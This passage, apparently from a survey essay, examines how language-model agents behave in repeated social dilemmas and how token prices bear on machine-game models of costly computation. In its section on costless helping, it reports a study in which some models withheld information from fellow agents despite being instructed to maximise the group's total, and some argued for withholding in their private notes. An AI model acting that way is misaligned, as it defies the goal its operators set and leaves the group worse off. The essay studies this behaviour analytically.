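| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models often cooperated until round 9 and then almost always defected. Apart from GPT-5 Nano, the models in the table played only against fixed strategies, such as tit for tat and grim trigger. Against grim trigger, cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns far more than always defecting, so their early cooperation was not a failure to reason back from the end.

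Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round about as often as in the one before. Some of their opponents always defected, so even a player who always returned cooperation would have had a cooperation rate well below 100%. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, like people who cooperate to the end of games they fully understand. He adds that the models may not apply backward induction. Halpern and Pass's charge for memory cannot explain the models' behaviour, because the prompt identified the last round.

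The agents in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment often said they defected because the game was ending. In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt showed the number of rounds remaining, much like the counter that Halpern and Pass propose for testing people. One agent defected in round 3 against an opponent who had cooperated twice, and explained that the opponent would have no future rounds in which to respond.

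In the last round of the public goods game, one agent decided to contribute nothing "since this is the last round". Madmoun and Lahlou found this pattern in every version of their experiment, including groups that had received no lessons. A model's stated reason may justify its choice without having caused it, but here the choice also fits the incentives.

Neither study required agents to count the rounds themselves. Many models defected in the last round when they could identify it, but these results don't show whether the same models would cooperate if the count were harder to keep.

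### Differences between models and generations

Affonso's overall cooperation rates range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Upgrading an agent to a newer model may therefore change how often it cooperates.

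Part of the range comes from differences between opponents. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other and fixed strategies, while nine more capable models played only fixed strategies, once per game and opponent. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds before its moves, compared with 50% for opponents of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more with Opus's opponents. But Opus also returned cooperation more often, 92.8% of the time compared with 68.5% for Haiku.

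Affonso likens the most capable Claude models to tit for tat because they cooperated after only about 4% to 9% of their opponents' defections. He likens Gemini 3 Flash, which did so after 0.3%, to grim trigger. These figures cannot distinguish the two strategies, which differ only once the opponent cooperates again.

The same model can behave very differently in different experiments. With any history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in practically every round of Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. In Affonso's cooperation games it cooperated only 19.9% of the time, and less often after cooperation (14.3%) than after defection (22.2%). Affonso's agents knew when the game would end, met a variety of opponents and had no instruction about the long run. Any of these differences could matter, so a cooperation rate describes how a model behaves in a particular set-up rather than a fixed trait.

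### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests language-model agents in a game where, unlike in a social dilemma, a selfish agent has no reason to defect. Ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information, and each always has two tasks that require four pieces. An agent can request missing pieces from the agents who hold them. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. Each agent earns revenue only from its own completed tasks, but all are instructed to maximise the group's total.

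A simple program that always requests, sends and submits what it can completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The table shows the models' results as a percentage of that number. Yadav and colleagues automated either the requests or the replies to find out why the models completed fewer tasks.

| Model | Normal game | Automated requests | Automated replies | Requests answered in the normal game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
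| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | 77% |

The last column can exceed 100% because some agents sent information that nobody had asked for. OpenAI's o3 did much worse than the less capable o3-mini, and across all eight models in the study, general ability did not predict performance.

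GPT-5-mini, o3 and o3-mini did well when the system answered every request on their behalf. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models understood the task but withheld information. In the private notes they wrote before acting, some agents argued for withholding it.

The case is strong for GPT-5-mini, which answered fewer than half of the requests it received, but weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% in the normal game. The automated system asked every holder for every missing piece, so agents may have faced many more requests than usual. If o3-mini had difficulty handling them, that could explain part of its fall from 50% to 17%.

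A small bonus for each truthful reply improved the results of models that had withheld information. By the same logic, charging agents a little for each message they send might discourage selfish ones from helping. The charge would turn the task into a social dilemma like the public goods game.

In one version of Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game, players also lost nothing by contributing. The game quadrupled the pot and split it equally among the four players, so each player got back one token for every token they contributed. Without communication, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview failed to coordinate and contributed nothing. When they could first exchange non-binding messages, they contributed everything.

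### Planning beyond the next move

Reasoning should support cooperation better if agents consider how opponents will respond in later rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares such agents with short-sighted ones.

The short-sighted agents use a method called Social Chain of Thought. They predict the opponent's next move and choose the action that earns the most against it in that round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is always defection, so an agent defects even when it correctly predicts that the opponent will cooperate. Kang proves that such agents eventually play an equilibrium of the stage game if they learn to predict each other's moves.

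The agents that plan ahead consider several strategies the opponent might be using and update the probability of each as the game goes on. In each round they draw one strategy according to these probabilities and work out the best plan against it for the rest of the game. A patient agent therefore cooperates if it draws grim trigger and defects if it draws constant defection.

Kang proves that the play of such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, but the proof doesn't establish which one. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so planning ahead makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

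The proof also assumes that agents learn enough about their opponents to know how well any plan would do against them. Agents who always cooperate with each other don't learn this, because they never find out what would happen after a defection. Suppose an agent believes there is a 90% chance that its opponent is using grim trigger and a 10% chance that it is cooperating unconditionally. Both strategies produce the same moves as long as cooperation lasts, so these probabilities don't change. In each round, the agent has a 10% chance of drawing unconditional cooperation from its beliefs, in which case it defects. If the opponent is using grim trigger, cooperation then ends for good. Planners can therefore settle into lasting cooperation only if they have some other reason to expect punishment.

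Kang tested both methods, along with an unmodified agent, on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Copies of the model played each other in five repeated games, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to competition over marketing promotions. Kang reports that, as the theory predicted, short-sighted agents could reach equilibria of the stage game but generally could not sustain outcomes that depend on future play, while agents that planned ahead could.

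This result is compatible with the finding that reasoning often reduces cooperation, because the content of the reasoning may matter more than its length. Liu and colleagues scored agents on how often they used words about the long term instead of words about past events and risk. With 80 rounds of history, the score averaged 0.50 in the combinations of model and game where cooperation stayed high and 0.34 in the others. This correlation cannot show that forward-looking reasoning caused the cooperation, but Kang's theory gives a reason it might.

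### Reasoning and memory without a price

Liu and colleagues, Affonso, and Yadav and colleagues score agents only on what happens in the game, with no deduction for reasoning or memory. A trial in Affonso's study cost about half a cent to run with the cheapest models and 15 cents with Claude Opus 4.6, but this did not affect the agents' scores. The agents also couldn't choose how much history to read. The studies therefore show how memory and reasoning change an agent's behaviour, but do not directly test machine-game models, in which computation reduces a player's payoff and players choose how much to use.

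Providers usually charge by the token, a small piece of text. A direct test would subtract this charge from each agent's score and let agents or their operators choose how much history and reasoning to use. Judging by Liu and colleagues' figures, the charge could either raise or lower cooperation.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of Llama-3.3-70B earned the maximum of 200 points per round without any history or reasoning, so their operators could save tokens by removing both without reducing the payoff. But an agent without history cooperates whatever its opponent does, so the other operator could earn 300 points per round with an agent that always defects. Rubinstein's players undermine cooperation in the same way when they drop their unused punishment states.

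A shorter history could restore cooperation between GPT-OSS-20B agents. With reasoning, two copies averaged 114 points each when they had 80 rounds of history and 199 when they had one. If both operators shortened the record to one round, they would pay for fewer tokens, and their agents would still remember enough to punish a defection.

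## Which assumptions about computation fail for AI agents that pay for inference?

Companies that offer language models charge for the text a model reads and the text it writes, including its reasoning. These charges are an inference cost, the cost of using a trained model to produce an answer. Theorists can use them to replace abstract fees, such as λ per state, with actual prices. Some assumptions of machine games fit AI agents fairly well, but others put a high price on things that cost an agent almost nothing, or leave out its largest expense.

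### What a rule and a deliberation cost

Providers set prices per million tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 for input and $40 for output, and Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list also puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40.

Suppose an operator's prompt contains a 40-token rule for punishing defections, which the agent reads once per round. The agent can also write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points. The table compares the costs of reading the rule and of reasoning with this gain, valued at one cent in one column and $100 in the other.

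| | Cost | Share of a one-cent gain | Share of a $100 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-token rule, Fable 5.2 | 0.032 cents | 3.2% | 0.00032% |
| 40-token rule, Haiku 5.5 | 0.0004 cents | 0.04% | 0.000004% |
| 2,000-token deliberation, Fable 5.2 | 8 cents | 800% | 0.08% |
| 2,000-token deliberation, Haiku 5.5 | 0.1 cents | 10% | 0.001% |

At one-cent stakes, a point is worth half a cent, so running the rule on Fable 5.2 costs 0.064 points per round. If the rule counts as one extra state, this cost is well below the 1/3 of a point at which lasting cooperation stops being an equilibrium. Deliberating before every move costs 16 points per round, more than the maximum of 5 that a player can earn. At $100 stakes, the same deliberation costs 0.0016 points per round.

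These prices change quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, at $10 and $50. An equilibrium that depends on computation costing more than some threshold could therefore disappear when a provider releases a new model.

### Choosing a strategy can cost more than running it

Rubinstein's model and Halpern and Pass's model charge players for running a machine but not for finding the best one. This assumption fits an operator who writes a prompt once and uses it for thousands of games, but it fits poorly if a reasoning model chooses its strategy during the game. On Fable 5.2, a single 2,000-token deliberation costs as much as reading the 40-token rule 250 times, so in a 20-round game, deciding on the rule would cost more than ten times as much as following it.

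The cost of working out a different strategy can keep players at an equilibrium. Halpern and Pass give the example of a designer who publishes the equilibrium strategy on a web page, so that players can use it for free but have to pay to implement any other. Suppose two operators download a free tit-for-tat prompt for a 20-round game. Defecting in the last round would gain an operator one cent, but finding this plan costs 8 cents of inference. An operator who plays once should keep the free prompt, while one who can reuse the plan in more than eight games should pay to find it. At $100 stakes, the plan would be worth paying for even in a single game. If the free prompt always defected, the same cost would keep both operators defecting.

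This protection also disappears if the agent reasons before every move anyway, because the operator has already paid for the thinking that might lead the agent to defect in the last round.

Machine games also leave out a player's decision about how much deliberation to buy. Many models offer an effort setting that controls how much they reason. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same mathematics, science, terminal and software tasks at different effort levels. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The setting behaved more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that the model adjusts to the difficulty of the task.

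Models often solved more tasks overall at higher effort, but they sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower effort. At the highest effort level tested on the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved five tasks it had failed at the second-highest level, but failed eight it had solved there. Each of these tasks ran only once per level, and a check with repeated runs found such reversals at about the rate expected by chance. The reversals are therefore weak evidence that more reasoning makes a model worse, but they show that someone who pays for a single run at higher effort cannot count on a better result.

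Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot easily judge its value even after using it. A car owner who pays for a repair may never learn whether the car needed it. After a successful run, the buyer of inference likewise doesn't know whether a cheaper run would also have succeeded. Models could not reliably choose the right effort level from a description of the task. It worked better to start at the lowest level and move up only after a check showed that the answer was wrong. This matched or exceeded the success rate of always using the highest level.

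In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that earns 3 points per round by cooperating can't tell whether it could earn 5 by exploiting its opponent unless it risks defecting.

Agents can use less computation per choice by turning experience into written rules. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) describes a system that reviews each finished game move by move and periodically condenses the lessons into about 20 general rules for the prompt. The paper tests the system with GPT-5 nano on tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, where a draw is the best possible result. After 100 practice games, the system drew 86.8% of its games, compared with 81.8% for a version that stored past games but had no reviews or rules. It also wrote fewer output tokens per move than the same model without any memory.

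The saving came during evaluation games, when the system did no reviewing, so it excludes the cost of learning. The rules also lengthen the prompt. Twenty rules of 40 tokens each would add 800 input tokens per move, which cost as much as 160 output tokens at current prices. A system like this spends mostly on deliberation at first, but ends up closer to a player in a machine game, whose main computational cost is maintaining a rule.

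### Paying for threats that go unused

A rule in a prompt adds to an agent's costs much as a state does in Rubinstein's model. The provider charges for the entire prompt in every round, including a punishment rule that the agent never applies. Halpern and Pass's framework is more flexible because a machine's cost can depend on the part of the input it reads, but the operator of a language model cannot reduce the charge by having the model skip irrelevant parts of its prompt.

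Two operators who are certain that their agents will cooperate would therefore both delete the punishment rule, just as Rubinstein's players drop their idle states. But an operator who is slightly uncertain may keep the rule, because it is worth having if the probability of meeting an agent that always defects is higher than the rule's cost in points. On Fable 5.2, that probability must be above 6.4% when the stakes are one cent, but only above about 1 in 156,000 when they are $100.

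Caching can reduce the cost further, because providers can store a prompt that an agent uses repeatedly and charge less for rereading it. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread a stored prompt, one fortieth of the normal input price. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal price for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. The fee for an idle rule therefore depends on the pace of the game. Agents that move every few seconds can reuse the stored prompt, while agents that move once a day pay the full price each time.

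The state cost fits much less well if the tendency to punish comes from the model's training. A provider charges the same price per token whatever the model has learned, so a tendency stored in the weights adds nothing to the cost of a round. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 usually answered defection with defection in Affonso's experiments, although nobody had given it that rule.

If a model is already disposed to punish defection, an operator who wanted it to cooperate unconditionally would have to add an instruction, which would cost more than leaving the threat in place. This reverses Rubinstein's argument, because the cheapest agent is one that can punish. Retraining could also remove the disposition, but it isn't always available. OpenAI, for instance, has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, who therefore can't use it to retrain a model. If training has instead made a model cooperate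 unconditionally, its operator has to pay for a rule to protect it.

An operator pays for reasoning about how to respond to a defection only when a defection occurs. The threat of punishment therefore costs nothing while both agents cooperate, and neither operator saves money by removing it. But if an agent needs 2,000 tokens to decide how to respond, punishing a one-cent defection costs 8 cents, and its operator might prefer to let the defection pass. A simple rule to defect in return avoids this problem.

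### Counting rounds and keeping records

In long games, a small charge for memory keeps Halpern and Pass's tit for tat an equilibrium, because players discount the gain from defecting in the last round but not the charge.

An AI agent may not need to remember anything, because its operator can run a few lines of ordinary code that count the rounds and put the number in the prompt in the last round. The agent then pays to read the number in the same round as it gains from defecting, so discounting reduces the cost and the gain equally. This cost protects tit for tat only if it is at least 2 points, the entire gain from defecting, however long the game is. At one-cent stakes on Fable 5.2, reading the number would have to take 1,250 input tokens, but it takes only a few. At $100 stakes, it would have to take 12.5 million tokens, more than 12 times the longest prompt the model accepts.

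Keeping a counter in every prompt costs more, but still not much. At five tokens per round, the total reaches one cent after 250 rounds. In a longer game, the counter would cost more than a one-cent defection gains, though the operator can avoid this by adding the number only at the end. Understanding what the number implies may be more expensive. On Fable 5.2, 250 tokens of reasoning cost one cent, so an agent that needs that much reasoning about the last round gains nothing from a one-cent defection.

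Carrying the full record of play is much more expensive than counting. If each round adds *k* tokens to the record, the agent reads *k* tokens in round 2, 2*k* in round 3 and so on. Over N rounds without caching, this adds up to

*k*N(N − 1)/2, or about *k*N²/2 tokens.

The table shows the total cost on Fable 5.2 for a five-token counter and for records that use 20 tokens per round.

| Rounds | Counter in every prompt | Record of the last round only | Full record |
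|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.0008 | $0.003 | $0.03 |
| 100 | $0.004 | $0.016 | $0.79 |
| 1,000 | $0.04 | $0.16 | $79.92 |

At one-cent stakes, full cooperation earns 1.5 cents per round, or $15 in a 1,000-round game. In games longer than about 190 rounds, reading the full record costs more than cooperation earns. If every earlier round came from the cache, reading the record over 1,000 rounds would cost about $2.20 instead of $79.92, but the total would still grow roughly with the square of the number of rounds.

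Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in software tasks. At higher effort, the number of model calls GPT-5.6-sol made per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4, a factor of 1.9. Its spending on input rose from $0.17 to $0.60, a factor of 3.5, which is close to the square of 1.9.

AI agents therefore do pay for memory, but mainly for long records. These charges give operators a reason to shorten the record, and shorter records raised cooperation for some of the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But the charges do very little to stop an agent from recognising the last round.

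The part of the record an operator keeps also affects whether an agent can respond to a defection. Halpern and Pass analyse a player whose payoff falls slightly with each piece of evidence it reads about an unknown fact. After a certain number of pieces, reading another would lower the payoff by more than the information is worth, so the player ignores all later evidence. They use this to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. An agent that saved tokens by ignoring later rounds of a repeated game would keep its early impression of the opponent and miss a later defection. A record of only the most recent round costs no more and lets the agent respond.

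Prices can also act almost like a cap on memory. On Haiku 5.5, when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, every token in it costs five times as much, including the first 100,000. An agent that keeps its full record, at 20 tokens per round, reaches this threshold after about 5,000 rounds. Without caching, the next round costs about 5 cents instead of 1 cent, so the operator has a strong reason to keep the record just below the threshold.

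### Who pays for the computation

In a machine game, the same player chooses the machine, receives the payoff and bears the cost of computation. For most AI agents, the operator does all three, and the model only makes the moves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, developers can choose among five effort settings, from low to max. They usually choose one before the agent starts work.

The theory fits AI agents better if the player is the operator and the machine is the combination of model, prompt and effort setting. Rubinstein's players choose their machines before the first round, much as an operator configures an agent. If the operator then leaves the agent alone, the situation matches ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which players can still cooperate fully despite costly states, after an opening series of defections that serves as a password. If the operator edits the prompt during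 the game, semi-perfect equilibrium is a closer match. This operator would delete the password and the punishment rule once cooperation had begun, so cooperation could not last.

A model that does not pay for its tokens has no reason of its own to save them. Sun and colleagues found that agents checked their work more at higher effort settings, including on tasks they also solved with less effort and tasks they failed either way. An operator can lower the effort setting but cannot be sure that the agent will stop when more reasoning is not worth the price. Machine games have no such conflict between operator and agent, because the machine does exactly what its owner selected.

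Some proposed agents would pay their own bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes a level of autonomy at which an agent can hold money, for example in a cryptocurrency wallet, and buy its own computing. The agent is self-funding if its expected revenue over some period covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inference + C_tools + C_cloud + C_transactions + C_retries.

The last term is the cost of failed attempts. A self-funding agent pays for its computation but only has to break even, whereas players in Rubinstein's machine game always prefer a simpler machine if it earns the same payoff. An agent that earns $100 per round could therefore keep an unused punishment rule indefinitely. At one-cent stakes, however, an agent that spends 8 cents on each deliberation would soon run out of money, even if its opponent always cooperated.

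### What players know about each other's costs

Halpern and Pass assume that players know what every machine costs to run. Providers publish their prices per token, but the number of tokens an agent will use is much harder to predict.

Rada and Lisý measured this for nine models, which played 100 games each of tic-tac-toe and Nim against a perfect opponent. In Nim, players take turns removing stones from piles, and in this version the player who takes the last stone loses. The models used high reasoning effort if they had such a setting. Most of the tokens in the table are reasoning tokens.

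| Model | Tokens per move, tic-tac-toe | Tokens per move, Nim | Optimal moves, tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 807 | 2,026 | 98.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 876 | 707 | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,899 | 3,070 | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2,245 | 4,804 | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 2,471 | 3,213 | 94.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3,772 | 5,234 | 95.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4,220 | 4,863 | 90.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,069 | 6,694 | 99.5% |
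| GPT-5 nano | 7,248 | 11,663 | 88.0% |

GPT-5 nano used nine times as many tokens per move as GPT-5.4 in tic-tac-toe and chose worse moves. In Nim, it used more than 16 times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. At $10 per million output tokens, the current price of both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, a tic-tac-toe move would cost between 0.8 and 7.2 cents. Actual costs also depend on each model's price, which varies even more than token use. Fable 5.2's output tokens cost 80 times as much as Haiku 5.5's.

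Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its share of optimal moves in tic-tac-toe from 75.8% to 92.2%, and its tokens per move from 351 to 1,899. GPT-5 nano improved by a similar amount but used about seven times as many tokens.

The wording of the game also affected how many tokens the models used. Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe as a story in which players try to cross a river in three jumps. The moves and outcomes match those of the original exactly, so an automaton would need the same number of states to play either version. Yet the nine models used between 1.5 and 4.4 times as many tokens per move as in ordinary tic-tac-toe. A count of states leaves out these extra tokens because they come from understanding the game's description rather than carrying out the strategy.

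Tic-tac-toe and Nim require players to look several moves ahead, which tit for tat does not, so these figures may overstate what a Prisoner's Dilemma requires. A model may still reason at length about a simple choice if its effort setting is high. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), the small open model gpt-oss-20b repeatedly gathered evidence and then drew a conclusion. At high effort, it used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens in each round of gathering evidence and 2,000 to 5,000 on each conclusion. The 2,000-token deliberation in the price example is short by comparison.

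The same experiment suggests that models do not use most of their tokens where reasoning helps most. Reasoning reduced the model's losses by 10.9 percentage points when the model was drawing conclusions but by only 3.0 points when it was gathering evidence, even though it used far more tokens gathering evidence. A player who chose the best machine after accounting for its cost would not divide its reasoning this way.

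Even turning reasoning off may not save money, so an operator can't assume that the simplest setting is the cheapest. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting. With no reasoning, these tasks took an average of 21.5 calls to the model, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Halpern and Pass's framework can represent uncertain costs by letting a machine's complexity depend on facts that the players do not know. Players then need to assign probabilities to the possible costs. An operator might estimate its own costs from a few hundred trial games, but it would know much less about an opponent's model, prompt and effort setting, so it would partly be guessing whether the opponent can afford to keep a punishment rule.

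Players also have to know, or learn, what the opponent will do. In Kang's model, the agents that plan ahead learn this gradually from the opponent's moves, but an agent that pays 8 cents each round to revise its beliefs may not find it worthwhile to keep learning when the stakes are one cent.

### Choosing prompts instead of machines

*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) describes a game in which players choose prompts. Each player has a fixed language model, some private information and a set of possible prompts. Given a prompt and the private information, the language model assigns a probability to each action. A pair of prompts is a reasoning equilibrium if neither player could raise its expected payoff by switching to another prompt in its set.

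A game in which players choose prompts describes an operator's decision more directly than one in which they choose automata. It also limits players to behaviour that some prompt can produce. Against a fixed opponent, the best available prompt can therefore do no better than a free choice of action probabilities, and it may do worse. Zhu points out that this doesn't carry over to games in which both players adapt, because a larger set of prompts can then leave a player worse off. Zhu proves that an equilibrium exists if both sets of prompts are finite and players can choose among them at random.

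Zhu's numerical example is less successful, because it doesn't show how prompts would lead players to one outcome over another. In a game of rock-paper-scissors, one prompt leads player 1 to choose the three moves with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and another leads player 2 to choose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Zhu reports an expected payoff of about 0.075 for player 1 and calls this pair of prompts an equilibrium. If that payoff were correct, the pair would not be an equilibrium, because player 2 would be losing 0.075 and could get 0 by switching to its other prompt, which makes all three moves equally likely. The payoff from the given probabilities is actually 0, as it is for every other pair of prompts in the example, so every pair is an equilibrium.

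The proposal covers a single round and does not charge players for longer prompts or longer reasoning. It can easily be extended to costly computation in repeated games by letting players choose prompts for the entire game and subtracting the price of their tokens from their payoffs. The result is a special case of Halpern and Pass's machine game, in which the machine is a language model with its prompt and the complexity is the token bill. Zhu's existence proof still works if drawing a prompt at random is free, because the number of prompts is still finite.

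Suppose operators in an endless Prisoner's Dilemma can choose from three prompts: always cooperate, always defect and grim trigger. Grim trigger needs the extra 40-token rule, which costs 0.064 points per round on Fable 5.2 at one-cent stakes. As in Rubinstein's model, it is not an equilibrium for both operators to choose grim trigger, but it is for both to choose always defect.

There is also an equilibrium in which both operators choose at random, with these probabilities:

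| Prompt | Probability | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 45.2% | 2.81 |
| Grim trigger | 48.4% | 2.81 |
| Always defect | 6.4% | 2.81 |

The probability of meeting a defector equals the cost of the rule in points, so the rule is just worth paying for. Enough operators keep it that constant defection is no more profitable than cooperation. In about 88% of matches, neither agent ever defects. At $100 stakes, the rule costs so little relative to the stakes that this share rises to almost 100%, and the operators divide about equally between grim trigger and unconditional cooperation.

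No operator has to draw a prompt at random if the population of operators already contains this mixture. But the calculation covers only three prompts, and other prompts might break the equilibrium. It also doesn't show that operators who start from a different mixture would ever reach this one.
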